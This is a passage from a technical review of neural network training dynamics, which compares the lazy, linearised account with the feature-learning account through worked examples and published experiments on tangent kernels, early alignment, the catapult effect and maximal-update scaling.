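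On either reading, the linear classifier explains far more of the network's performance than we would expect from its accuracy alone. But "almost all" is too strong for the end of the phase, when between a fifth and a quarter of that performance is unexplained. In the example with 75% accuracy, a ratio of 0.80 corresponds to agreement on about 85% of the images. The evidence is also slightly weaker for the task of separating the first five classes from the last five. Many linear classifiers do about equally well on that task, so the researchers chose one by fitting it to the network's own outputs at T₀, which gave it an advantage over the random classifier.

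How much the network learns in this phase depends on the task. A prediction that is 58% accurate carries only 0.019 bits about the label. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained an 18-layer residual network to separate the first five classes from the last five, and it exceeded 90% accuracy, or at least 0.53 bits. The linear phase therefore accounts for less than 4% of what that network eventually learned about the label. On the digits, by contrast, the best linear classifier reaches 87% accuracy.

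After T₀, the linear classifier's contribution levels off and doesn't later shrink, while the network continues to improve. This bears on whether shortcuts persist. To see what follows the linear phase, Nakkiran and colleagues compared the residual network with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers, which they had trained to imitate the residual network's final predictions. When the residual network first performed as well as each smaller network, the smaller network explained 0.68, 0.72 and 0.72 of its performance. Random classifiers of equal accuracy explained 0.20, 0.31 and 0.40. This suggests that the network learns progressively more complex functions, but the stages overlapped more than they did with the linear classifier.

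Nakkiran and colleagues warn that the boundary between the network's two classes need not be linear in this phase. In one of their examples, the inputs lie almost along a line in the plane and a linear rule labels them, with 10% of the labels wrong. After a few hundred steps, a linear classifier agrees closely with the network's predictions where the data lie, even though the network's boundary is very curved elsewhere. Their claim therefore concerns inputs like the training data and implies little about unusual ones. This is a serious limitation for studying shortcuts, which cause trouble when the inputs change.

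Reviewers also objected that the paper did not explain why the effect occurs or test settings in which it might fail, such as other optimisers or unusual starting weights. Nakkiran and colleagues left the explanation to future work.

### Why the starting kernel favours linear functions

In *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) explain the effect for networks with one hidden layer. They argue that the tangent kernel at the start of training is close to the kernel of a linear model if the inputs have many coordinates and the examples are nearly perpendicular to one another.

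The mechanism is easiest to see when only the first layer trains and the units are ReLUs. Let the inputs have d coordinates and length √d, and let r = x · x′/d be the normalised inner product of two of them. A ReLU unit has slope 1 when it is active and 0 when it isn't, so a training step on x affects the prediction at x′ only through units that are active at both. Averaged over the random starting weights, the kernel is r times the probability that a unit is active at both inputs. This probability is ¼ for perpendicular inputs and in general ¼ + arcsin(r)/2π. Hence

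K = r/4 + r²/(2π) + r⁴/(12π) + …

The term r/4 is exactly the kernel of a linear model, and the other terms make the network non-linear. At r = 0.1, the linear term is 0.025, the next is 0.0016 and the third is about 0.000003. For two different examples with d independent coordinates, r is typically about 1/√d, so 0.1 is typical when d = 100.

The difference in learning speed is larger than these figures suggest, because the linear term spreads its weight over d patterns, one per coordinate, while the r² term spreads a much smaller weight over roughly d²/2 patterns, the products of pairs of coordinates. For a large enough number n of examples with standard normal inputs, each linear pattern has an eigenvalue of about n/(4d), and each product of two coordinates has one of about n/(πd²). If the kernel stayed fixed, a network with 100 input coordinates would take about 79 times as long to learn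 a product as to learn a linear pattern.

### The theorem

Hu and colleagues' theorem for the first layer makes these assumptions:

- The network starts with an output of zero and trains on the square loss, averaged over the examples.
- Each input is a linear transformation of d independent coordinates with mean zero and no heavy tails. The average variance per coordinate is 1, and the variance along any single direction is at most a constant, so a few directions can't dominate.
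- The number of examples and the number of hidden units are both at least of order d^(1+a), for some fixed a between 0 and ¼.
- The learning rate η is well below d.
- The labels lie between −1 and 1, and are otherwise arbitrary.

The comparison model is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant, trained by gradient descent at the same learning rate. The theorem covers every step up to

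T = c · d log d / η

where c is a constant. Throughout this window, the mean squared gap between the network and the linear model is, with high probability, at most of order d raised to a negative power proportional to a. The gap therefore vanishes as the inputs gain coordinates. A similar bound holds on new data from the same source.

The window lasts about as long as a linear model needs to approach its optimum. If all directions of the data have variance 1, the eigenvalues of the linear model's kernel matrix are about n/(4d) for ReLU. Because the loss is an average over n examples, each step multiplies the error in a linear pattern by about 1 − η/(4d). After T steps, a fraction d^(−c/4) of the error remains, which is small when d is large. So if no direction has a very small variance, both the linear model and the network come close to the linear optimum by the end of the window. This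 agrees with Nakkiran and colleagues' observation that the first phase lasts until the network matches the best linear classifier.

### Why the proof uses the spectral norm

To prove the theorem, Hu and colleagues need the network's kernel matrix to be close to the linear model's. They show that if the difference between the two matrices has size ε and the network's kernel changes little during training, the root-mean-square gap between the models' predictions after t steps is at most of order ηtε/n. At the end of the window, this bound is of order ε · d log d / n, so it is useful only if ε is well below n/d, the size of the linear kernel's largest eigenvalue.

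The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is too large for this purpose. The difference comes mainly from the r² term, which averages 1/d for independent coordinates of variance 1. The linear model's constant absorbs that average, leaving a fluctuation of order 1/d in each of the n² entries, so the Frobenius norm is about n/d. The spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, is only of order n/d^(1+a), because the fluctuations have mixed signs and largely cancel when the matrix acts on any one vector. The gap is then of order log d / d^a, which goes to zero.

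Hu and colleagues checked this by simulation, with 10,000 examples and 20,000 hidden units. The spectral norm of the difference fell as d^(−1.263) and the Frobenius norm as d^(−0.718), while the linear kernel itself shrinks as 1/d. Increasing d from 100 to 1,000 therefore reduces the relative error by a factor of only about 1.8.

The same comparison shows why the theorem needs many examples. For a ReLU network, the kernel of an input with itself is ½, but the linear term gives only ¼. The extra ¼ on the diagonal lets the network adjust its output on one training example without affecting the others, in effect memorising it. This effect doesn't grow with the number of examples n, but the eigenvalue n/(4d) of a linear pattern does. Learning from shared patterns therefore dominates only if n is much larger than d.

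The width condition keeps the kernel from changing much during the window. The weights move a distance of at most order √(d log d), which has little effect on the kernel if there are many more hidden units than coordinates. During the window, the network is approximately linear in both the weights and the input. The theorem does not restrict training after that, so the network can leave the lazy regime while it learns the rest of the task. The width can also be much smaller than the number of examples, which makes the theorem more relevant to ordinary networks than the infinite-width results.

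When both layers train, the required width rises to order d^(2+a), and the learning rate must be well below 1 for activations with a non-zero average, such as ReLU. A full-size CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so d^2 alone is over 9 million. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so we can't conclude that a narrower network would fail, but it doesn't cover networks of normal size.

### The length of the input

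Training the second layer also adds a nonlinear feature. The average activation of a ReLU unit over its random starting weights is about 0.4‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input. Longer inputs activate the units more strongly, so the network can quickly learn a function of the input's length, which no weighted sum of coordinates can express. Hu and colleagues include this feature in their comparison model, and for a general activation function it is a quadratic in the length.

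Hu and colleagues tested whether the length feature was necessary on the target y = ‖x‖/√d + ReLU(a · x), where a is a fixed vector. The model with the feature followed a ReLU network's test loss much more closely than a purely linear model did. If all inputs have the same length, the feature is constant. In their image experiments, they rescaled every image to mean 0 and variance 1, which gives all of them the same length. They also used the error function (erf) as the activation, which makes the feature vanish.

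### Targets with no linear part

Suppose the label is +1 when the first two coordinates have the same sign and −1 when they differ. Neither coordinate is correlated with the label on its own, so the best linear prediction is zero. The theorem still applies, because it requires only that the labels be bounded. The network's output therefore stays near zero throughout the window, except for what it fits using chance correlations in the training set. A linear model can fit about d/n of the variation in the labels this way. With 50 coordinates and 20,000 examples, that is 0.25%.

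If no linear function of the input does better than chance on a task, the linear-first account predicts a plateau in the loss, followed by non-linear learning. Describing the early network as "learning a linear function" would then be correct but uninformative. Separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five comes fairly close to this case, since a linear classifier reaches only 58% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Hu and colleagues' argument gives no reason to expect a network to learn a shortcut early if the shortcut has no linear part.

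### Experiments

To test the theorem, Hu and colleagues trained a two-layer network of width 256 on 20,000 random inputs with 50 coordinates. Each label was the sign of the output of another two-layer network, of width 5. For about 1,000 steps, the network and the linear model had indistinguishable training and test losses, and their outputs on five randomly chosen test examples agreed closely. The network then kept improving after the linear model had stopped. When the researchers increased the number of coordinates, the gap between the two models shrank, as the theorem predicts.

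They also used 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and horses, reduced to 8×8 pixels with three colour channels, or 192 coordinates. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one, each with four hidden layers. They split the errors on 2,000 test images into a part that linear functions of the input could correct and a remainder. Both networks matched the linear model for about 1,000 steps, and only then began to reduce the remainder.

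With batches of 500 images, 1,000 steps amount to 50 epochs. The learning rate was roughly 0.01 divided by the kernel's largest eigenvalue, about 1/200 of the stability limit, which is about 2 divided by that eigenvalue. At the limit, about five steps would give the same product of learning rate and steps. We therefore can't apply the figure of 1,000 steps to ordinary training, and a network trained at a much higher rate may not follow the same path.

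On full-size images, the fully connected network agreed well with the linear model early in training on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The convolutional network also agreed well with it on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the agreement ended sooner. Hu and colleagues have a theoretical result for convolutional networks, but it requires an infinitely wide network without pooling, whose filters are longer than about the square root of the input size. The filters in practical image networks are often only three pixels wide.

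Photographs don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions about the data either. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so most of the variance lies in a few directions, and two images can have a large inner product. At r = 0.7, the linear term in the ReLU kernel is 0.175 and the remaining terms add 0.086, about half as much. The case for the account on photographs therefore depends mostly on the experiments, which are good evidence that linear learning comes first in small networks at low learning rates. Fully connected networks fit the account better than convolutional ones.

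### The constant prediction comes first

Before a network learns a linear function, it often learns to give the same answer to every input. The best such answer under the square loss is the average label. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) calls this the optimal constant solution.

The kernel explains why this can happen so early. A bias term on the output layer adds the same amount to the kernel of every pair of inputs, so an error on any example shifts all the outputs together. The resulting eigenvalue is of order n, while those of the linear patterns are of order n/d. A ReLU network can learn the constant quickly without the bias term. When both layers train, its kernel is about 1/(2π) + r/2 for nearly perpendicular inputs. It therefore learns the constant about d/π times as fast as a linear pattern, or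 about 32 times as fast with 100 coordinates. This fits Jacot and colleagues' finding that the top eigenvector on handwritten digits was almost constant.

Rubruck and colleagues proved that deep networks without activation functions must learn the constant solution first if they have bias terms and the inputs and labels are suitably symmetric. They then trained convolutional networks on eight classes of MNIST digits, with labels arranged in a hierarchy from general to specific. The average output moved close to the average label before the network began to tell the classes apart. They report similar results on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a dataset of face photographs.

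Convolutional networks without any bias terms behaved the same way. To find out why, Rubruck and colleagues placed each class of digit in its own region of a larger image, which removed all correlation between the classes. The early move towards the constant solution then disappeared. Either bias terms or correlated inputs can therefore produce it, and correlated inputs are common. The researchers also trained people on a version of the task over three days. They also overused the most general labels at first, although the experiment couldn't show which mechanism was responsible in people.

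With two equally common classes labelled +1 and −1, the constant solution is zero and this stage can't be seen. It matters when one class is more common, as in Waterbirds, where most of the birds are landbirds and the constant solution is to answer "landbird" every time. An experimenter who sees many errors on waterbirds very early in training should rule out the constant solution as the cause before attributing the errors to the background.

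### Statistics of increasing order

What a network learns after the constant can also be described by which statistics of the data it uses. According to *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for a science of training dynamics, Refinetti and colleagues showed in 2023 that networks first use the differences between the class means, then the covariances (how pairs of coordinates vary together), and only later statistics that involve three or more coordinates at once.

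This sequence fits the linear-first account. If a linear model starts at zero and trains on labels of +1 and −1, its first step changes the prediction at x in proportion to Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x). For two classes of equal size, this sum is proportional to the inner product of x with the difference between the class means. The network's first linear function therefore compares each input with the two average images. Later steps also depend on how the coordinates vary together across the whole data set, which is how the linear model reaches its optimum. Using differences in covariance between the classes requires products of coordinates, which belong to the r² term of the kernel.

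Belrose and colleagues extended the result to real data in 2024. During training, they tested networks on artificial data that matched the real data only in its low-order statistics. The loss on the artificial data fell while the network relied on those statistics, then rose once its predictions came to depend on higher-order statistics that the artificial data lacked. The rise doesn't establish that the network stopped using the simpler ones.

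*Position* distinguishes this tendency from that of learning slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones, which many researchers also call spectral bias. The first concerns the statistics of the data and the second the frequencies in the learned function, and neither straightforwardly generalises the other. The paper also raises the possibility that networks simply learn whichever patterns occur disproportionately often, and that in natural data those patterns may happen to be simple ones. Hu and colleagues' theorem counts against this as a complete explanation, since it derives a preference for linear functions from the network's own kernel. But the theorem applies only to inputs without strongly dominant directions, and natural data have such directions.

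### Transformers and language models

Researchers have recently looked for the same order of learning in transformers, the networks behind current language models. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The simplest prediction, the unigram distribution, is based only on how common each token is. A bigram prediction also uses the preceding token.

These match the stages described so far quite closely. The unigram distribution ignores the input, so it is the constant solution for this task. A bigram prediction is linear in the input if we encode the previous token as a list with a 1 in that token's position and 0 elsewhere. The score of each possible next token, before the softmax, is then a weighted sum of the list's entries.

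*Position* reports findings from 2025 that language models' predictions correlate with unigram probabilities very early in training, and that the models form a small bigram subnetwork early on. It attributes the second finding to Chang and Bergen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, describes Belrose and colleagues' link between n-gram frequencies (how often sequences of n tokens occur) and the moments of the vectors that represent tokens. On this view, language models capture interactions among a few tokens well early in training and fit more complex structure later.

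*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) ran a more controlled test, training transformers on a mixture of two kinds of random sequence. In one kind, each token depended only on the previous token, and in the other it depended on the previous three. The models reliably learned the bigram statistics, even when the simpler sequences were a small fraction of the mixture. They needed more steps to learn the four-token statistics as the mixture became more unbalanced, though larger batches partly offset this. The smallest model never learned the four-token statistics. A pattern's frequency therefore matters as well as its complexity, but frequency alone doesn't explain why the simpler pattern remained easy to learn when it was rare.

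*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) finds that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, learn pairwise statistics before higher-order ones, as networks trained to predict labels or tokens do.

The strength of the preference for simple patterns also varies. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with SAM, an optimiser that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Transformers trained with SAM learned the different directions of the data's covariance at more equal speeds, so their preference for simple patterns was weaker. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) finds that the preference depends on design choices, especially the activation function.

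The evidence from language models supports the order of learning better than it supports linearity. These experiments measured how well a model captured particular statistics, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues measured how much of a model's performance a linear classifier explained. A transformer could reproduce bigram frequencies closely while its output also depended on earlier tokens in ways those comparisons would miss. Hu and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover transformers either, so the early bigram stage is best regarded as an analogue of linear learning in image classifiers that hasn't been confirmed to share the same mechanism.

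## The feature-learning account: the weights leave the linearisation early

On the feature-learning account, the linearisation fails early in training. The tangent kernel and the hidden units change fastest near the start, often before the loss has fallen much, and these changes affect what the network learns first. This account allows early predictions to be simple, but differs from the lazy account on how the weights produce them.

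### Two small weights

Take the network f(x) = uvx with both weights starting at 0.01, and train it with the square loss on a single example whose input and label are both 1. The learning rate is 1 and the steps are infinitely small. The two weights stay equal, so the kernel u² + v² is always 2f, where f is the output at x = 1. The network and its linearisation then obey

df/dt = 2f(1 − f) and df/dt = 0.0002(1 − f).

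The network's output follows an S-shaped curve and reaches one half at t ≈ 4.6. The linearisation doesn't reach one half until t ≈ 3,465, because its kernel stays at 0.0002 while the network's kernel grows 10,000-fold, to 2. Each weight moves by 0.99 as the network fits the label, whereas it would have to move by about 50 in the linearisation. Chizat and colleagues' criterion κ, which must be far below 1 to guarantee lazy training, is about 5,000 here.

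Most of the proportional change in the kernel happens before the loss visibly falls. The kernel has doubled by t = 0.35, when the loss has fallen by only 0.02%. By t = 2.3 it has grown a hundredfold and the loss has fallen by 2%. The linearisation is therefore accurate for almost none of the learning.

But f(x) = uvx is linear in the input throughout training, so simple early predictions are not evidence that training is lazy. To test that, we have to check whether the kernel changes or compare the network with its linearisation.

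With a single input, the kernel can only change in size. With several inputs, the weights of each hidden unit also have a direction, which changes first in networks that start with small weights.

### Early alignment in ReLU networks

Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, analyse this process for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit has input weights w and one output weight a, and contributes a · max(0, w · x) to the output. While the output is close to zero, the error on each example is simply its label, so the units don't influence one another. With the square loss, each unit follows

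dw/dt = aD and da/dt = w · D, with D = (1/n) Σ yₖxₖ

where n is the number of training examples and the sum runs over those on which the unit is active.

Suppose w and a both start at a small size λ. The rate of change of w is also of order λ, so w can turn through a large angle in a time that doesn't depend on λ. Growing to a size of order 1 takes longer, a time proportional to ln(1/λ). The unit's contribution to the output is a product of its weights, so it starts at order λ². If λ is small enough, the units therefore finish turning while the network's output is still almost zero and the loss has barely changed.

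As a unit turns, it can become active on new examples, which changes D. Its direction settles once it points along the D produced by the examples it is active on, or directly against it if the output weight is negative. Boursier and Flammarion call such a D an extremal vector. They prove that by a time proportional to ln(1/λ), almost every unit has either aligned with one of these vectors or become inactive on all the training data. There are usually few extremal vectors. Most earlier studies that traced training from start to finish involved one or two, so a network with thousands of units may represent only a couple of directions when the loss begins to fall.

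One small data set that meets the conditions of their second theorem has inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9, with labels 1, 0.1 and 1. Each input has a second coordinate fixed at 1 to provide a bias term. A unit that has a positive output weight and starts out active only on the right-hand example turns towards (0.9, 1). That direction has a positive inner product with the other two examples, so the unit becomes active on the middle one and then on the left-hand one. Once it is active on all three, D is (0, 0.7), and the unit ends up pointing along the constant coordinate. Every unit with a positive output weight ends up pointing in this direction unless it starts out inactive on all three examples.

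These units then grow together. A ReLU unit active on every training example is linear on those examples, so the network can only approach the best linear fit, which here is 0.7 at all three points. According to the theorem, it stays there forever. The loss falls by 73% and then stops falling, however many units the network has, although two units could fit the data exactly. In an experiment on similar data, the units had already aligned after about 3,000 iterations, but the output was still nearly zero. The output was close to the linear fit by about 6,500 iterations and was at that fit after 2 million.

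This is linear-first learning without lazy training. The network learns the best linear fit to its training data by turning all its useful units until they act as a single unit. When a unit is active on every example, D is also the direction in which a linear model starting from zero takes its first step. The linear-first and feature-learning accounts can therefore predict the same early function, and an experiment that records only the network's predictions can't distinguish them.

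The theorems assume infinitely small steps and a starting scale below a threshold. The threshold doesn't depend on the width, so the results also cover infinitely wide networks. Boursier and Flammarion say it is unclear how the threshold changes with the number of examples or coordinates. Their general alignment result also assumes the absence of certain saddle points, near which a unit could turn arbitrarily slowly. The permanent failure to fit depends on the particular data, the small starting scale and ReLU's sharp corner, so it doesn't imply that ordinary networks get stuck at a linear fit.

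### Silent alignment

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, describe a similar process in the tangent kernel. They call it silent alignment because the kernel's eigenvectors turn towards the target before the loss falls much.

Their main calculation concerns a network with two layers of small weights and no activation function. The target is sβ · x, where β is a vector of length 1 and s is the size of the target. They assume whitened data, meaning that the researcher has rescaled the inputs to vary equally in every direction. At the start, the average kernel is proportional to x · x′ and favours no direction. In a time of about 1/s, it becomes proportional to

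x · x′ + (β · x)(β · x′).

A pattern along β now has twice the eigenvalue of a pattern in any other direction, or L times the eigenvalue in a network with L layers of weights. After this, the kernel changes only in overall size, and the loss falls as the kernel grows. With s = 1 and a starting size of 0.0001, the formula for that growth gives exactly the S-shaped curve of the two-weight example.

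Alignment time doesn't depend on the starting scale σ, but the loss falls at a time proportional to ln(s/σ²), so making σ smaller separates the two phases. In networks with three or more layers, shrinking σ makes both times grow at the same rate, though in simulations alignment still came before the loss had halved.

If the kernel's eigenvectors settle before the loss falls, the trained network makes nearly the same predictions as a fixed-kernel model that uses the final kernel. Atanasov and colleagues tested this on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on 1,000 whitened images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1. The kernel aligned with the labels by about time 50, but its size and the loss did not begin to change until about time 300. A fixed-kernel model using the final kernel reproduced the trained network's predictions on test images well, while one using the initial kernel did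 not. A fixed-kernel formula can therefore describe the finished network even though the lazy account is wrong about its training, so a good fit supports the lazy account only if the formula uses the initial kernel.

Real data are rarely whitened, and this weakens the effect. If Σ is the matrix of correlations between the input coordinates, the first layer initially aligns with Σβ instead of β. Suppose the target depends equally on two uncorrelated coordinates, one with variance 9 and the other with variance 1. The early alignment weights the first coordinate nine times as heavily as the second, and the network has to correct this while the loss is falling. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the final kernel described the trained network less well than it did on whitened images, but still much better than the initial kernel did. The kernel keeps turning while the network learns the task, so feature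 learning on such data isn't silent.

A simple scaling argument suggests that this early change also happens in nonlinear networks. Atanasov and colleagues consider a network with L layers of weights whose activation function, like ReLU, scales in proportion to its input, and estimate how fast the slopes change relative to the loss. The ratio is of order σ^(−L), so when the starting scale σ is small, the kernel changes long before the loss does. This ratio is κ again, here large rather than small. The argument doesn't establish that the kernel has finished turning by the time the loss falls, which silent alignment also requires.

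### Unequal scales between layers

A small starting output isn't enough to cause feature learning. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, show that the relative size of the layers matters as well, and the two-weight network illustrates this. During training with infinitely small steps, u² and v² change at the same rate, so their difference δ = u² − v² stays constant. It follows that the kernel is

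u² + v² = √(δ² + 4f²).

If δ is large, the kernel barely changes as f grows from 0 to 1. The table compares three pairs of starting weights that all give a starting output of 0.0001.

| Starting weights | Kernel at the start | Kernel at the end | Time to reach an output of 0.5 | Time for the linearisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2 | 4.6 | 3,465 |
| 1 and 0.0001 | 1 | 2.24 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
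| 10 and 0.00001 | 100 | 100.02 | 0.0069 | 0.0069 |

These networks compute the same function as each other at the start and end of training, but only the balanced one moves far from its linearisation.

When there are several inputs, whether training is lazy also depends on which layer is larger. Kunin and colleagues solve the model f = a(w · x) exactly, where a is the single output weight and w is the vector of input weights. If both layers have a learning rate of 1, the kernel is a²(x · x′) + (w · x)(w · x′). If a starts much larger than w, which they call an upstream initialisation, w learns quickly because its gradient is proportional to a. The term a²(x · x′) dominates the kernel and stays nearly constant, so the kernel hardly changes and training is lazy.

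A downstream initialisation, with w much larger than a, produces lazy training followed by feature learning. The network first fits the target as well as it can along the initial direction of w, with a nearly constant kernel. Then w slowly turns towards the target, and the kernel changes. The delay before this change grows with the size of δ. An experimenter who stopped after the first phase would wrongly conclude that the network was lazy.

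In ReLU networks, an upstream initialisation has the opposite effect, because turning w changes which inputs activate the unit. Moving w by 0.01 at right angles turns it by 45 degrees if its length is 0.01, but by only about half a degree if its length is 1. An upstream ReLU network can therefore change its activation patterns, and with them its kernel, while its weights move only a short distance. Measuring total weight movement would miss this feature learning. In a downstream ReLU network, the units keep almost the same directions and the network stays lazy, unless it has too few units to fit the data that way.

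Kunin and colleagues trained wide ReLU networks to imitate a narrow one, and found the lowest test loss with a small overall scale and an upstream initialisation. They also trained a one-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, a task known for grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it predicts well on new data. Shrinking the initial values of the embedding, which holds less than 6% of the weights, greatly shortened this delay. These experiments suggest that the balance between layers affects how soon useful features appear. But the exact theory covers only small models, and the finite, noisy steps of real training don't keep δ constant.

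### Large learning rates

A network can also leave its linearisation because the steps are too large. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, work this out for a network with n hidden units and no activation function. Its output on a single training input of 1 is f = u · v/√n, where u and v are the weight vectors of the two layers, and the target is 0. The kernel is λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n. With learning rate η, each step changes the two quantities as follows, without any approximation:

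f → (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

λ → λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4).

As n goes to infinity, the terms in f²/n vanish. The kernel then stays constant, as in the linearisation, and the output grows without limit if η is above 2/λ.

The real network's output starts to grow in the same way. But once f² is comparable to n, the kernel begins to shrink under the second equation, if ηλ is below 4. When ηλ falls below 2, the output shrinks again and training converges. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. It occurs for learning rates between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, where λ₀ is the starting kernel. Higher rates make training diverge.

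For example, let n = 1,000, λ₀ = 2 and f = 1. At a learning rate of 0.8, the output shrinks by 40% at each step and the kernel falls only from 2 to 1.997. At a learning rate of 1.5, the output would double in magnitude at every step under the linearisation, without limit. In the actual model, it reaches a magnitude of 19 at the fifth step, when the loss is about 370 times its starting value. One step later the kernel has dropped to 0.56, and it eventually settles near 0.12.

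The growth takes a number of steps proportional to ln n, so it ends quickly even in wide networks. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested the prediction on a fully connected ReLU network trained on MNIST and a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10. In both, the loss rose for fewer than 10 steps. ReLU networks could be trained at learning rates up to about 12/λ₀, where λ₀ is the top eigenvalue of the starting kernel matrix. This limit is higher than the simple model predicts.

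With a fixed number of training steps, the best accuracy always came from a learning rate above 2/λ₀. This comparison favours high rates, so the researchers also ran one that held the product of learning rate and number of steps constant. High rates still did at least as well as low ones. This is hard to reconcile with the lazy account, because its linear model diverges at the rates that gave the best results.

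These experiments used the square loss and plain gradient steps. Momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, raises the learning rate at which even a linear model becomes unstable. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) also reports a catapult effect under logistic and exponential losses, depending on how separable the two classes are. It covers only networks without activation functions and leaves non-linear networks and small random batches as open problems.

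### Feature learning at any width

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, show that how the starting weights and the learning rate scale with the width determines whether all of these effects disappear in a large enough network, as the infinite-width theorems might suggest.

In a network with one hidden layer of n units, the scaling that Jacot and colleagues used gives each output weight an effective size of about 1/√n. A training step moves a unit's activation in proportion to its output weight, so the movement shrinks toward zero as the network widens. Together, the n units still change the output by n · (1/√n) · (1/√n), which is of order 1.

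Yang and Hu's maximal-update parameterisation (μP) shrinks the output weights to about 1/n and multiplies the effective learning rate of the first layer by n. Each activation then changes by an amount of order 1, so the output changes by n · (1/n) · 1, which is also of order 1. For one hidden layer, this is equivalent to the mean-field scaling, under which the kernel of the widened two-weight model doubled at any width. They extend the approach to deep networks by choosing the scaling so that every layer's weights change as much as possible without making the activations or the output blow up.

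They also prove a dichotomy for every scaling in which the starting weights and the learning rate are powers of the width, except those that blow up or never change the output. As the width goes to infinity, each of these scalings either changes the features or keeps a fixed kernel throughout training, but never both. The proof covers tanh and a smooth approximation of ReLU, for a number of training steps that doesn't grow with the width. Some such condition on the activation is necessary, because a linear network in which only the first layer trains has moving features and a constant kernel.

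With standard starting weights, the learning rate has to shrink as 1/n, where n is the network's width, to keep the output from blowing up, and the infinite-width limit is then a fixed-kernel model. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) likewise contrasts the maximal-update scaling with the standard and tangent-kernel scalings, which leave the features essentially as they were at initialisation. It adds that under another proposed scaling, infinitely wide networks with more than four layers start at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, which makes it hard for them to learn features.

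Learned word vectors are useful because related words end up close together, but Yang and Hu found that the vectors remained essentially random in the kernel limit. On a test of word analogies, the infinitely wide maximal-update network did better than both the kernel limit and networks of finite width. The finite networks' results approached those of the infinitely wide maximal-update network as they got wider.

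In wide networks, each weight changes very little even when the features change a lot. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) explains why. In a square matrix connecting two layers of n units, the starting weights have a typical size of 1/√n, and an update that changes the features has entries of about 1/n. With n = 10,000, these are 0.01 and 0.0001, so each weight changes by about 1%. But the starting weights are random, so their 10,000 contributions to a unit largely cancel, leaving a sum of order √10,000 · 0.01 = 1. The entries of the update line up with the incoming activations, so their contributions add up to 10,000 · 0.0001 = 1. A 1% change in the weights can therefore change a unit's input by about as much as its original size.

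Yang and colleagues conclude that whether the weights of a wide network "move only a negligible amount" depends on how the movement is measured. The entries of the update are tiny, but its spectral norm is as large as that of the starting matrix. Studies that cite small weight changes as evidence of lazy training should therefore report the spectral norm of the update or measure the kernel directly.

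### The case for a near-linear window

A defender of the lazy account can reply that most of these examples use unusual settings. Starting weights as small as 0.01 in a two-weight model and extreme imbalances between layers are deliberate choices. With ordinary initialisation and small steps, training is nearly linear for a period. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) states that very wide networks correspond to a linear model when the learning rate is below 2/λ₀.

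Experiments by Lewkowycz and colleagues give some support for this. At learning rates below 2/λ₀, the kernel's top eigenvalue stayed constant throughout training. That evidence is incomplete because the kernel's eigenvectors can turn while its size hardly changes, as they do during silent alignment. Lewkowycz and colleagues also found that linear behaviour can return after a catapult. When they linearised a fully connected network again at step 10, the new linear model matched the real network's final accuracy for learning rates up to about 4/λ₀, while a linearisation around the starting weights did not. In that network, a linear description failed only at the beginning of training.

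Hu and colleagues' theorem is a stronger reply because the near-linear period it guarantees in wide networks at low learning rates still allows feature learning later in the same run. Their image experiments used learning rates far below the stability limit, while the catapult experiments used rates above it, so the results don't contradict each other.

Both sides can therefore accept that a near-linear window exists under some conditions. They disagree about how much of the loss a network removes before its kernel changes substantially. In the two-weight example with small starting weights, the loss had fallen by 0.02% when the kernel doubled. In Chizat and colleagues' model at α = 0.1, it had fallen by 19%, and at α = 10 the kernel never doubled. These toy models don't determine the figure for an ordinary image network at an ordinary learning rate. Researchers have to find that by measuring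 kernel drift during training.

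## How long real networks stay near their linearisation

The accounts disagree about how much a network learns before its linearisation stops describing it. Researchers have measured this by comparing the tangent kernel at different times, comparing the network's predictions with those of its linearisation, and switching from ordinary to linearised training partway through a run. These methods can give different answers for the same network.

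### Kernel drift

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measure drift by the kernel distance

1 − ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖K′‖)

where K and K′ are the kernel matrices at two moments in training, ⟨K, K′⟩ is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The distance is 0 if one matrix is a multiple of the other. Dividing it by the time between the two measurements gives the kernel velocity, which they computed over intervals of 0.4 epochs.

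This distance does not depend on the overall size of the kernel. In the two-weight network that started at 0.01, the kernel grew 10,000-fold, yet the distance would have been zero throughout. Lee and colleagues instead used the relative change ‖K′ − K‖ / ‖K‖, which also reflects changes in size.

Both measures depend mostly on the largest eigenvalues. In the kernel that Jacot and colleagues computed for handwritten digits, the top eigenvalue was 42 times the second. If training kept the top eigenvector but replaced the second with a perpendicular one, the kernel distance, counting only these two components, would be only about (1/42)², or 0.0006. Yet the first pattern that distinguishes one digit from another would have changed completely.

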